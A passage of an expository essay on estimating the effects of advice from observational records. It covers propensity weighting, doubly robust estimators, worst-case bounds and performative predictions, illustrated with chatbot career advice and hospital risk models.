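Even if the developer solves that problem and knows how all 1,000 users fared, she still has to deal with selective uptake. If she has recorded everyone's motivation, she can do this by giving more weight to the kinds of people who are underrepresented among followers, and doing the same among non-followers.

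The weights depend on the propensity to follow, written e(X), which is the probability that a user with recorded characteristics X follows the advice. In the example, e(X) is 0.8 for motivated users and 0.2 for unmotivated ones. Let Y be 1 if the user does well and 0 if not, and let N be the number of users. The developer estimates two shares:

- **If everyone followed:** (1/N) × the sum of D × Y / e(X) over all users.
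- **If nobody followed:** (1/N) × the sum of (1 − D) × Y / (1 − e(X)) over all users.

D is 1 for followers and 0 for non-followers, so the first sum includes only followers and the second only non-followers. Dividing by the probability of the choice a person made counts that person more than once. Only one in five unmotivated users follow the advice, so each one who does counts five times.

| | People | Of whom do well | Probability of this choice | Weighted number who do well |
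|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motivated followers | 480 | 336 | 0.8 | 336 / 0.8 = 420 |
| Unmotivated followers | 80 | 24 | 0.2 | 24 / 0.2 = 120 |
| Motivated non-followers | 120 | 84 | 0.2 | 84 / 0.2 = 420 |
| Unmotivated non-followers | 320 | 96 | 0.8 | 96 / 0.8 = 120 |

The weighted total is 540 for both followers and non-followers. So an estimated 54% of users would do well whether everyone followed the advice or nobody did, and the false gap of 23 percentage points disappears. The weighting works because a user with propensity e(X) has that probability of being a follower and counts 1/e(X) times if she is one, so each user counts once on average.

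Like any other adjustment for recorded characteristics, the method fails if there are hidden confounders. It also requires overlap, which means that every kind of user sometimes follows the advice and sometimes doesn't. A developer can check for overlap only in the characteristics she has recorded.

Overlap can fail when a rule removes one of the options. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2018) point out that some defendants are not eligible for bail, so nobody sees how they would have behaved if released. A user whose visa ties her to her employer may similarly never follow advice to change jobs, and no weighting can make up for people who are missing from the data. When experts consistently reject a certain kind of case, De-Arteaga and colleagues propose treating their agreement as evidence of what the outcome would have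 been. Treating chatbot users as experts in this way would be risky because they are often wrong about when to ignore advice, as the pension experiment showed.

When overlap is poor, the estimate is unbiased but unreliable. Suppose only 2% of the 400 unmotivated users follow the advice instead of 20%. Those 8 users represent all 400, so each counts 50 times. If one more of them does well, the estimated success rate for all 1,000 users rises by 5 percentage points. At 20%, there would be 80 followers, and one more success would raise the estimate by half a point.

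### When motivation is missing from the records

If the developer has no record of motivation, she sees only that 560 of 1,000 users followed the advice, so she uses a propensity of 0.56 for everyone. The weighted totals are 360 / 0.56 = 643 for followers and 180 / 0.44 = 409 for non-followers. The false gap of 23 points returns because giving all followers the same weight doesn't change their average.

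Rough propensity estimates remove part of the gap. If the developer estimates the propensity as 0.7 for motivated users and 0.3 for unmotivated ones, the totals are 560 and 417, which leaves a false gap of 14 points.

When cases are selected for reasons the records don't show, a model trained on them can rank other cases in the wrong order. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models to predict from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, which patients would go on to have a stent or bypass operation. They could train only on patients whose doctors had ordered an invasive test. In pairs of tested patients where only one had such an operation, the models gave that patient the higher risk score 74% to 77% of the time. In pairs of untested patients where only one had a serious cardiac event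 within 30 days, the models gave that patient the higher score only 38% to 48% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

Schubert and colleagues' explanation is that doctors order the test for someone with a normal-looking ECG only if something else worries them, such as severe symptoms. Among tested patients, a normal ECG can therefore be associated with disease. The outcome differed between tested and untested patients, which may account for some of the drop, but a simulation without that difference produced the same reversal. In the simulation, weights based on the true probability of testing, including the doctors' other reasons, prevented the reversal, but weights based on the ECG alone did not. A chatbot's developer, similarly, usually doesn't know users' other reasons for following or ignoring advice.

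Doubly robust estimators combine the weights with a prediction, m(X), of how likely a user with characteristics X is to do well if she follows the advice. Each user contributes m(X) + D × (Y − m(X)) / e(X), where D is 1 if she followed the advice and 0 if not, Y is her outcome, and e(X) is her propensity to follow it. For followers, the second term adds a weighted correction for the prediction's error. The average of these contributions is right if either the predictions or the propensities are right.

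Suppose the developer knows the true propensities but predicts that 50% of every group will do well, which gives 500 successes among 1,000 users. Among motivated followers, 336 did well instead of the predicted 240, and dividing the difference of 96 by their propensity of 0.8 adds 120. Among unmotivated followers, 24 did well instead of 40, and dividing the difference of −16 by their propensity of 0.2 subtracts 80. This gives the correct total of 540. If she instead correctly predicts 70% and 30% but uses a propensity of 0.56 for everyone, neither group needs a correction and the total is again 540. If she gets both the predictions and the propensities wrong, the total is 500 + 80 / 0.56, or about 643. A developer who cannot see motivation will normally get both wrong, so a doubly robust estimator doesn't protect her from a hidden confounder.

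### Recommender systems

Companies that recommend films, songs and products have used these methods for years, because people mostly watch and rate what they expect to like. *Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) compares showing someone a film to giving a patient a drug, and weights each rating by the inverse of the probability of observing it.

A test of the method used a set of film ratings with the gaps filled in, so that every person's rating of every film was known. Only 5% of the ratings were then revealed, mostly high ones, as happens in practice. One set of predictions wrongly gave five stars to some films that deserved one star, and another gave five stars to the same number of films that deserved four. The second set was more accurate, with an average error of 0.026 compared with 0.102. But an unweighted average of the errors on the revealed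 ratings was 0.173 for the second set and only 0.011 for the first, because few people rate films they would give one star. The method's weighted estimates matched the true errors.

In that test, the researchers knew the propensities because they had set them. With real users, Schnabel and colleagues had to estimate them. They trained a system on songs that Yahoo users had chosen to rate, then tested it on ratings of randomly chosen songs. Weighting reduced the average squared error from 1.89 to 0.99. In a similar test with shoppers choosing coats, the error fell only from 1.20 to 1.09, possibly because the researchers estimated the propensities for songs using a small random sample of ratings, but estimated those for coats using recorded characteristics such as the shopper's age and gender. The datasets also differ in other ways, so the comparison only suggests this explanation.

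Small propensities are a problem here too. Schnabel and colleagues found that deliberately overestimating them can be better, because the result varies less even though it is somewhat biased. *A Survey on Causal Inference* (2020) lists later methods for recommender systems that reduce variance or use doubly robust estimation.

A company can avoid estimating propensities by randomizing part of what it shows people and recording the probabilities. Bottou and colleagues did this with the search engine Bing in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012). Bing displayed an advert prominently only if its score exceeded a threshold, and the researchers multiplied the thresholds by a random number on each page. From 22 million pages, they estimated what would have happened if the thresholds had been lower, giving more weight to pages that happened to have low thresholds. They also ran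 the system with thresholds about 18% lower on separate traffic, and the results closely matched the estimates. The randomness slightly increased the number of prominent adverts but had no detectable effect on clicks or revenue.

Bottou and colleagues discarded the few observations with very large weights, then calculated how much those observations could have changed the answer. This shows whether the range of possible answers is wide because the sample is small or because the system almost never tried the option in question. If the sample is small, the company needs more data of the same kind. If the option was rarely tried, more of the same data will barely help, and the company needs to try that option more often.

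### The probability that a person acts on advice

The designers of an advertising system know how it turns a search into a page of adverts, because they built it. Bottou and colleagues note that the designers don't know how users decide what to click. This matters little if they only want to compare ways of choosing adverts, since the weights then depend only on the system's own probabilities.

Chatbot developers are in the same position if they want to grade the act of giving advice. Suppose a chatbot recommends a training course to a random 30% of jobseekers. The developer can estimate the recommendation's effect by comparing the outcomes of those who received it, weighted by 1/0.3, with the outcomes of the others, weighted by 1/0.7. Hidden confounders can't bias this comparison, because the developer set the probabilities. Grading the course itself is harder, since the relevant probability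 is then that of a person taking the course, and she may decide for reasons the developer never learns. Ma, Bastianello and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy*, treat these probabilities as unknown, which they say is generally the case in practice.

Developers sometimes fail to record even how likely their system was to make each choice. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) used past conversations to compare rules for choosing an AI health coach's tools and reply style. The researchers had to estimate the coach's probabilities afterwards, and their estimates differed from the actual frequencies by an average of about 16 percentage points for tools and 5 for styles. They also weighted each rating by the inverse of the estimated chance that the user would leave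 one. These two sets of estimates account for what the coach did and who rated it, but not for whether users followed its advice.

When a system chooses between a few tools or styles, the probability of each choice (its propensity) stays reasonably large. A long written reply is almost never repeated word for word, so its propensity is close to zero and its weight would be enormous. *OTROPE* (2026) proposes a way to evaluate a new language model using an older model's conversations without calculating how likely either model was to write each reply. This may solve the problem of tiny probabilities, but it does not correct for users choosing which advice to follow.

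Users' traits can bias the records even when the developer knows exactly what everyone chose. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) considers people choosing between language models, whose traits may influence both which model they pick and how they judge its answers. For example, experts might prefer one model and also be harsher critics, which would make that model look worse than it is. Methods for handling this bias combine the large set of usage records with a smaller amount of randomised data.

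*What Do We Care About in Bandits with Noncompliance?* (2026) studies how to choose advice that people may ignore, and distinguishes the value of a rule for recommending actions from the value of a rule for assigning them. Suppose one course raises a jobseeker's chance of finding work by 20 percentage points, but only 10% of people take it when a chatbot recommends it. Another raises the chance by 10 points, and 50% take it. If the effects are the same for everyone, recommending the first course raises the average chance by 2 points and recommending the second raises it by 5, so the second is the better recommendation even though assigning everyone to the first would help more.

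*The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022) models a person who follows each recommendation with some probability and otherwise does what she would have done anyway. *Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2026) addresses a similar problem in treating hepatitis C in patients with HIV. Doctors who choose a treatment as if every patient will take it perfectly may give it to the wrong people, so the study predicts how well each patient would adhere to each option.

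These methods need estimates of uptake and of how much the action helps, which are hard to get from ordinary records. *Mind the Gap* (2023), which studies whom to encourage to take up a service, assumes that encouragement affects outcomes only by changing who takes it up. It also assumes that the records contain every confounder of take-up and outcome. For a chatbot, the records would have to include users' motivation, their health and whatever they know but haven't mentioned.

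### Worst-case bounds

A developer who doubts these assumptions can still draw some conclusions from her records without them. Suppose she knows only that 360 of the 560 users who followed the advice did well. If all 1,000 users had followed it, those 360 would still have done well, and anywhere from none to all of the 440 who didn't follow it would have too. The share who would do well if everyone followed the advice is therefore between 36% and 80%.

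The true figure, 54%, is well inside this range. The range is 44 percentage points wide because 44% of users did not follow the advice, and it would be just as wide with a million users if the same share followed it.

The effect of following is harder to bound. If the developer also knows that 180 of the 440 non-followers did well, then between 18% and 74% of all users would do well if nobody followed. Following the advice could lower the success rate by as much as 38 percentage points or raise it by as much as 62. For any outcome that either happens or doesn't, this range is always 100 points wide and includes zero, because the developer sees how each user did either with following or without it, but never both. Worst-case bounds alone therefore can't show that following advice helped.

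Assumptions can narrow the range. If we assume, for example, that followers would have done at least as well as non-followers under either choice, the effect can be no greater than the raw gap of 23 points. This assumption is reasonable if motivated people follow the advice more often, but it would be wrong in the earlier example of the persistent cough, where the sickest people were the most likely to see a doctor.

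The developer can also assume a limit on how much the two groups differ. Suppose she is confident that the non-followers, had they followed the advice, would have had a success rate no higher than the followers' 64% and at most 30 points below it. Then between 51% and 64% of all users would do well if everyone followed. Readers who think 30 points is too little can substitute their own figure. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) develops bounds for judging predictive algorithms when the people who made the original decisions may have known things missing from the data.

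Evaluators can still tell which of two options is better when the bounds on each are wide. Suppose two models forecast which users would do well if they followed the advice. Both make the same forecast for each of the 440 non-followers. Among the 560 followers, one model is right for 400 and the other for 350. The first model's overall accuracy is therefore between 40% and 84%, and the second's is between 35% and 79%. These ranges overlap, but the first model is 5 points more accurate however the non-followers would have done, because the two models would be right about the same non-followers.

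*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) applies this reasoning to algorithms that must be both accurate and fair to two groups of people. The recorded outcomes are sometimes enough to show that an existing algorithm falls short of the best available combinations of accuracy and fairness. Liu, Molinari and Velez then construct a replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. They prove this when accuracy is the share of people classified correctly and fairness is how similar the two groups' shares of favourable decisions are. If there are no hidden confounders and overlap is good, their method uses inverse-propensity weighting to give a single answer instead of a range.

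Bounds can also help a developer choose what to recommend. Ma and colleagues show that a limit on how many people ignore a recommendation can rule out some options before anyone looks at individual records. Suppose trials have shown that 80% of people would do well if everyone took action A, and 50% if everyone took action B. If at most 10% of users ignore whichever action the chatbot recommends, at least 70% will do well when it recommends A and at most 60% when it recommends B. A is then the better recommendation, regardless of which users ignore the advice or what they do instead.

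## Advice that changes the outcome it predicts

Suppose a chatbot tells a jobseeker that she has a 70% chance of getting a job. If hearing 30% instead would have changed her chance, the prediction affects the outcome, which researchers call outcome performativity.

Let X be what the chatbot knows about a user, p the prediction, and Y the outcome, with Y = 1 if she gets the post and Y = 0 if she does not. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, study the following quantity:

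E[Y | X = x, do(prediction = p)]

This is the average outcome for people with characteristics x if somebody sets their prediction to p. The "do" means the prediction is set this way, which rules out confounding. Suppose that among jobseekers with the same qualifications, 40% would get the job after being told their chance is 30%, and 50% would get it after being told 70%. The prediction is partly self-fulfilling, since the higher figure raises their chances by 10 percentage points. Both predictions are still wrong, because 30% is too low and 70% is too high.

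A prediction can change the outcome by changing what the user does, as when a warning of redundancy prompts her to find another job. It can also change expectations and effort. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues mention the Pygmalion effect, in which high expectations improve people's performance. Researchers have documented this effect in education, sport and organisations. Other people may also see the prediction and act on it. A bank that expects an applicant to default may charge her a higher interest rate, which makes her more likely to default.

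Expectations and other people's reactions can change the result of the same action. A developer who wants to know whether applying is a good idea must therefore decide whether she means applying with the chatbot's encouragement or without it.

The definition also assumes that each person's outcome depends only on the prediction made about that person. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives an example that fits the definition, in which a school predicts which students will fail to graduate and offers them extra help. Car navigation doesn't fit, because a driver's travel time also depends on what the system recommended to other drivers. A career chatbot could have the same problem if it advised thousands of users to apply for the same few jobs.

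### Whether a public forecast can come true

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would change the economic activity it predicted and so invalidate itself (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023, *Performative Prediction*). In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a false belief that makes people act in ways that make it true. According to *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), he illustrated it with an invented story of a bank run.

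In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a public forecast can affect events and still come true. Simon considered election forecasts, which may draw voters towards the leading candidate or the trailing one. Let p be the share of the vote that a forecast gives a candidate, and let R(p) be the share she gets once voters have seen it. The forecast comes true if R(p) = p.

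If the forecast p is 0, her share R(p) can't be lower than the forecast, so R(p) − p is zero or positive, and if the forecast is 1, her share can't be higher, so R(p) − p is zero or negative. If R has no sudden jumps, R(p) − p must therefore equal zero at some forecast from 0 to 1, and that forecast comes true. This is the one-dimensional case of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which the proof uses for forecasts of several quantities at once.

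For example, suppose some voters desert whoever seems to be winning, so that R(p) = 0.6 − 0.2p. If the forecast were 60%, the candidate would get 48% of the vote, but if it were 50%, she would get 50%. In the jobseeker's case, if her chance rises steadily with the prediction, a prediction of about 43% would be accurate.

More than one forecast may come true once people act on it. Depositors might all leave their money in a bank after hearing that nobody will withdraw, and all withdraw after hearing that everybody will. Either forecast would be accurate, but the second would make the bank fail.

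The proof shows that a correct forecast exists but not how to find it. In *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, Palacio-Vera (2023) objects that the forecaster would have to know R, and therefore how far people will believe the forecast. This would be hard for a chatbot's developer to know, given that participants in the pension experiment moved only about halfway towards the AI's recommendation on average.

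In Palacio-Vera's model, the difficulty of making a correct public forecast depends on how people respond to one another. Some people do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a traffic jam. If enough people do this and everyone learns from past errors, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct secret one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how far people will believe it. In a bank run, people copy what they expect others to do. A public forecast that everyone believes can then come true even if no correct secret forecast was possible, so the forecaster's main problem is being believed.

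Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, also found that in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data. This holds even if the economy is otherwise well behaved.

### Accurate forecasts of events they influence

The fixed-point argument also fails when the outcome jumps, which often happens when people act on a threshold. Suppose a school gives extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below 60%. In one group of students, 75% would graduate with help and 50% without it. No single prediction for this group comes true, because 75% graduate if the school's model predicts less than 60%, and 50% graduate if it predicts 60% or more.

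Randomising the predictions solves this. The model could give 40% of these students a prediction just under 60% and the others exactly 60%. On average, 60% of them would graduate (0.4 × 75% + 0.6 × 50%), so anyone who checked all the predictions near 60% together would find them correct.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that accurate prediction is always possible, however sharply outcomes respond to predictions. Accurate here means that predictions match outcomes on average, both overall and within many groups defined by people's characteristics and the predictions they received. He assumes that outcomes lie within a fixed range and that each person's outcome depends only on their characteristics and the prediction they received, so the result doesn't contradict Jordan's, which is about an economy.

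Perdomo also shows how to find such predictions without knowing how people respond. One method makes predictions one at a time, with each outcome known before the next prediction. For each figure it might predict, it adds up its past errors (outcome minus prediction), giving more weight to errors on similar people who received similar predictions. It then predicts a figure for which this total is zero. If the total is still positive at 100%, it predicts 100%, and if the total is still negative at 0%, it predicts 0%. This keeps errors from building up in one direction, whatever happens next.

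After n people, the method has produced n prediction rules. For each new person, the final forecaster picks one of these rules at random and uses its prediction. The guaranteed limit on the forecaster's average error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, the same rate as for events that predictions don't influence. Halving the limit therefore takes about four times as many people. Chatbot developers would struggle to use the method, mainly because they seldom learn the outcomes.

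These predictions can be accurate and still undesirable. In the school, random predictions leave 60% of the students without help. If the model instead predicted 59% for all of them, its predictions would look 16 points too low, but 75% of the students would graduate instead of 60%.

Perdomo shows that predictions can be correct on average and still have large errors. He imagines an event whose probability is one percentage point above the prediction when the prediction is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise. A forecaster who mixes predictions of 50% and very slightly more can be correct on average. But the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between predictions and outcomes, is then 0.25, the worst that any prediction rule can do here. Always predicting 0% would give an error of only 0.01, because the event would then happen 1% of the time.

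A forecaster can therefore reduce her error by making the outcome easier to predict, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call steering, as opposed to learning. Perdomo argues that good prediction in such settings requires steering, but predictive error doesn't show which way to steer. A forecaster who always predicted 100% would also have an error of 0.01. If the event were heart disease, one of these equally accurate forecasters would have almost eliminated it and the other caused it in nearly everyone. Perdomo suggests that the measure of a forecaster's performance could also reward good outcomes.

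### A forecast that looks wrong because it helped

Doctors often want a prediction to be self-defeating. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) points out that people predict a medical condition to prevent it.

Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 40% risk of deteriorating. Their doctors treat all of them, and 10 deteriorate. If the model was right about the risk without treatment, 40 would have deteriorated, so acting on the predictions spared 30 people. But comparing the predictions with the outcomes makes the model appear to overestimate the risk fourfold.

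A worse model would do better on the usual scores. The mean squared error of the 40% prediction is 0.18. A rival model that gave every patient a 10% risk would have an error of 0.09 on the same records, but only because doctors treated patients in response to the 40% prediction and fewer of them deteriorated. If the hospital switches to the rival and doctors see no reason to treat patients with a 10% risk, 40 of the next 100 similar patients deteriorate, and the rival's error rises to 0.33.

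The records fit another explanation equally well. Perhaps the model exaggerated the risk, only 10 of the 100 patients would have deteriorated without treatment, and the treatment had no effect. To tell these explanations apart, the hospital needs to know what happens to similar patients who aren't treated.

It would help if the model gave a separate prediction for each action, such as a 40% risk without treatment and a 10% risk with it. The doctors' records could then confirm the second figure. The first would still need evidence from untreated patients, but nobody would mistake the 10 deteriorations for proof that it was wrong. A chatbot could tell a user that she has a 40% chance of losing her job if she does nothing and a 10% chance if she retrains. If she retrains and keeps her job, her case helps grade only the second prediction.

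### A model that looks better because it did harm

In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam and colleagues describe the opposite case. A hospital gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. Experts advise it to treat fewer people because of the side effects. To choose the patients with the best prospects, the hospital uses a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But radiotherapy was helping these patients, because fast-growing tumours respond better to it.

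The example is hypothetical, but doctors do use predictions this way. Van Amsterdam and colleagues cite scores for small cell lung cancer, such as the Manchester score, which doctors use to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook.

Suppose the example has 100 patients with slow tumours and 100 with fast ones. Of those with slow tumours, 60 survive for six months with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast tumours, 50 survive with it and 20 without it.

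A common measure of such a model is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen survivor a better prediction than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and a model that always ranks the survivor higher gets 1. Here, the model ranks every patient with a slow tumour above every patient with a fast one.

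| | Slow tumours: survive / die | Fast tumours: survive / die | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital treats everyone | 60 / 40 | 50 / 50 | 0.55 |
| Hospital treats only slow tumours | 60 / 40 | 20 / 80 | 0.71 |

When the hospital treats everyone, 110 patients survive and 90 die, which makes 9,900 pairs of one survivor and one patient who died. The model ranks 3,000 pairs correctly and 2,000 wrongly, and 4,900 are ties, so the AUC is (3,000 + 2,450) / 9,900, or 0.55. After the change, 30 more patients die, leaving 80 survivors and 120 deaths, which makes 9,600 pairs. The model ranks 4,800 correctly and 800 wrongly, and 4,000 are ties, so the AUC rises to 0.71 and the model appears much better at telling patients apart.

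Career advice could go wrong in the same way. A chatbot that encourages only users who already have good prospects, and tells the rest not to apply, would widen the gap between the two groups. Its predictions would then look better, even if the people it discouraged had the most to gain from applying.

### When a rising AUC means harm

A rising AUC can also be good news. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out which it is under these assumptions:

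- The model divides patients into two groups, such as those with slow and fast tumours.
- Before the hospital used the model, it treated either everyone or no one.
- It now treats only patients whose predicted probability is above a threshold, which one group exceeds and the other does not.
- The share of patients in each group stays the same.

Under these assumptions, the hospital changes the treatment of only one group. The AUC therefore rises if that group's results move away from the other group's, and falls if they move closer. Anyone who knows which group's treatment changed can tell from the AUC whether its patients did better or worse.

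| Who gets treatment now | Earlier policy | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the better outlook | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with the better outlook | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

The tumour example belongs in the first row. The hospital withdrew treatment from patients who already had the worse outlook, so the AUC could rise only if they did even worse. The 100 patients with a 40% risk belong in the last row if doctors previously treated no one. Suppose there are also 100 patients with a 10% risk, whom the doctors still leave untreated. Before the hospital used the model, 40 of the first group and 10 of the second deteriorated, giving an AUC of 0.70. Treatment guided by the model then prevents 30 deteriorations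 in the first group, so 10 patients in each group deteriorate and the AUC falls to 0.50, the same as guessing.

A hospital would be wrong to withdraw the model because its AUC fell. Van Amsterdam and colleagues say that this suggests another way to interpret studies such as the one by Wong and colleagues, who evaluated a widely used model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A low AUC may mean that a model works badly in new hospitals or that doctors are acting on its warnings successfully.

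The paper also uses simulations to test whether a model's AUC can rise while the model causes harm only under unusual conditions. The simulations varied the size of the groups, the difference between their prospects and the effect of treatment. Harm and a rising AUC occurred together even when treatment effects were moderate and similar in both groups, and in some cases the AUC rose by more than 0.1. The problem therefore doesn't require extreme numbers, but the simulations cannot show how common it is in hospitals.

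Van Amsterdam and colleagues find that the monitoring plans of the US Food and Drug Administration and the European Medicines Agency focus mainly on predictive performance. They instead recommend randomly choosing which caregivers can use the model, then comparing patients' outcomes. They would use the table only to work out whether a hospital that skipped such a test may have done harm.

### Models that stay calibrated

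The AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients, so it would not change if every predicted probability were halved. A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often the outcome occurs. For example, 60% of the patients it gives a 60% chance of survival should survive.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model was calibrated on past patients and remains calibrated once a hospital acts on it, it has not changed any group's average outcome. A calibrated model predicts each group's past survival rate, so if its predictions are still right afterwards, that rate has stayed the same. Either the hospital treats the group as it did before, or the treatment has no effect on the group's survival. They conclude that such a model is useless for making decisions.

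This goes slightly too far, because treatment can matter in ways the model doesn't predict. Suppose the hospital had withdrawn radiotherapy from the patients with slow tumours instead. Survival would have stayed at 60% and 50% and the AUC at 0.55, and the predictions would still have been calibrated. But 100 patients would have avoided the side effects of a treatment that didn't help them, which was the purpose of the policy.

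A loss of calibration shows that something has changed, and its direction shows whether outcomes were better or worse than predicted. In the tumour example, the model predicted that 50 of the patients with fast tumours would survive, but only 20 did. Among the 100 patients with a 40% risk, 10 deteriorated instead of the predicted 40. If the model was calibrated beforehand, these gaps are the difference between each group's outcomes before and after the hospital used the model. Van Amsterdam and colleagues warn that such comparisons are unreliable, because other policies may have changed at the same time, or outcomes may have been improving or worsening anyway.

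### More than two groups or a mixed earlier policy

Real models usually distinguish more than two kinds of patient, and doctors rarely treat everyone or no one. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave these cases to future work, but simple examples show that the table can give the wrong answer in them.

AUC can also fall when patients are harmed, although the table's first row says that a falling AUC means benefit. This happens if we add a third group of patients to a hospital that used to treat everyone. With treatment, 12 of 20 patients survive in the group with the best outlook, 50 of 100 in the middle group, and 20 of 100 in the group with the worst outlook. The hospital now treats only the group with the best outlook. Without treatment, only 10 patients in the middle group survive, while the worst group still has 20 survivors because the treatment never helped it. Overall, 40 more patients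 die, and the AUC falls from 0.68 to 0.55 because the model still ranks the middle group above the worst group, although the middle group now does worse.

A mixed earlier policy causes a different problem, because treatment can change for both groups at once. Suppose there are two groups of 100 patients, one with a better outlook than the other. Doctors used to treat a random half of each group, and now they treat everyone in the group with the better outlook and no one in the other. The effect depends on how much each group gains from treatment.

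| | Better outlook: survival with / without treatment | Worse outlook: survival with / without treatment | AUC before and after | Total survivors before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 70% / 40% | 50% / 30% | 0.58 to 0.70 | 95 to 100 |
| Hospital B | 60% / 50% | 50% / 20% | 0.60 to 0.71 | 90 to 80 |

The AUC rises by a similar amount in both hospitals, but the new policy saves 5 lives in hospital A and leads to 10 more deaths in the other. Even in hospital A, 10 fewer patients survive in the group with the worse outlook. An evaluator therefore can't judge the policy from the AUC, and has to decide whether better survival in one group justifies more deaths in another.

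The calibration result still holds if the earlier policy was mixed, because its proof only compares each group's survival before and after the policy change. It can fail when a model gives the same prediction to people who respond differently to treatment. Suppose a model gives 200 untreated patients a 50% chance of survival, and the hospital starts treating all of them. Treatment raises survival to 70% for half of them and lowers it to 30% for the other half. 100 of the 200 still survive, so the 50% prediction remains calibrated, although the new policy harms half of these patients. If there are only two groups and the model gives each a different prediction, gains and losses cannot cancel out in this way.

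A chatbot's developer can't rely on either result, because the chatbot's users differ from one another in far more ways than these patients do, and they were already getting advice from friends, colleagues and search engines before they used it.

### Measuring the effect of a prediction from past records

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show that a developer usually can't learn from her records how predictions affect outcomes if her model is deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same prediction to people with the same recorded characteristics.

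Suppose a chatbot gives each jobseeker a qualification score x between 0 and 1, and predicts that her chance of getting a job is x. In the records, the share of jobseekers with score x who get jobs is 0.8x. At least three explanations fit this equally well.

| Share who get jobs | What it means | Effect of raising every prediction by 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8x | Only qualifications matter | None |
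| 0.5x + 0.3p | Both matter | 3 points more get jobs |
| 0.8p | Only the prediction matters | 8 points more get jobs |

The records can't separate the three because p always equals x, so nobody with a score of 0.5 ever received a prediction of 60%. This is another failure of overlap, and more records from the same model won't fix it.

If the developer ignores the effect of predictions on outcomes and trains a new model on people's characteristics and outcomes alone, the new model may predict poorly as soon as she uses it, because it learned how people fare when they hear the old model's predictions. In a simple case where outcomes rise in proportion to predictions, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that the additional error grows with the square of the effect's strength and with the average squared difference between the two models' predictions.

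The developer can do better if she has recorded the old model's predictions and at least one of three conditions holds.

The first is that the predictions contain some randomness. For example, a company might add random noise to its predictions to protect people's privacy. Similar people then receive different predictions, and differences in their outcomes show the effect of the predictions. The developer can learn how a prediction affects a certain kind of person only if the old model had some chance of making that prediction for them. Randomness may also be unacceptable. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues point out that a bank would have to charge people random interest rates to learn how the rates affect repayment.

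The second is that the model's predictions follow a more complicated pattern than the direct effect of people's characteristics. Suppose the developer knows that qualifications (x) affect job prospects linearly, but the chatbot's prediction is x². If the share of people who get jobs is 0.5x + 0.3x², the x² term must come from the prediction, so the prediction's effect is 0.3. This works only if the developer is right that the direct effect of qualifications is linear. Otherwise, she would mistake the curved part of that effect for an effect of the prediction.

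The third is that the model gives only a few distinct predictions. Suppose a chatbot tells jobseekers who score at least 0.6 that they are strong candidates and tells the rest that they are weak ones. Jobseekers with scores of 0.59 and 0.61 are almost equally qualified, so if those with 0.61 get noticeably more jobs, the difference is probably due to what the chatbot told them. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design. It measures the effect only on people close to the threshold, and the developer can extend the result to others only by assuming that the prediction would affect them equally.

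Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested these ideas on US census data, to which they added simulated effects of predictions. They trained one model on people's characteristics alone and another that also used the recorded predictions, then tested both on outcomes under a new set of predictions. When the original predictions came from a deterministic linear model, the second model was less accurate than the first because it wrongly attributed the whole outcome to the prediction. When any of the three conditions held, even if that meant only a little randomness in the original predictions, the second model was as accurate as one trained directly on data from the new predictions.

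These tests show that the method can recover an effect whose form the researchers chose, but real effects may be harder to recover. The errors also grew as the new predictions moved further from the old ones, so Mendler-Dünner and colleagues recommend changing a model gradually.

A chatbot's developer, like the designers of the search adverts, can record everything the chatbot's choices depend on. Many chatbots also choose their words partly at random, so the same message can lead to different predictions. But two users rarely write the same message, so the developer has to decide which conversations are similar enough to compare.

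The method also assumes that one user's prediction doesn't affect another's outcome. If a chatbot tells one jobseeker that she is a strong candidate for a job, she may gain an advantage. If it tells all the applicants the same thing, they may all prepare better while the number of jobs stays the same. An estimate based on the first case would then overstate the benefit of encouraging everyone.

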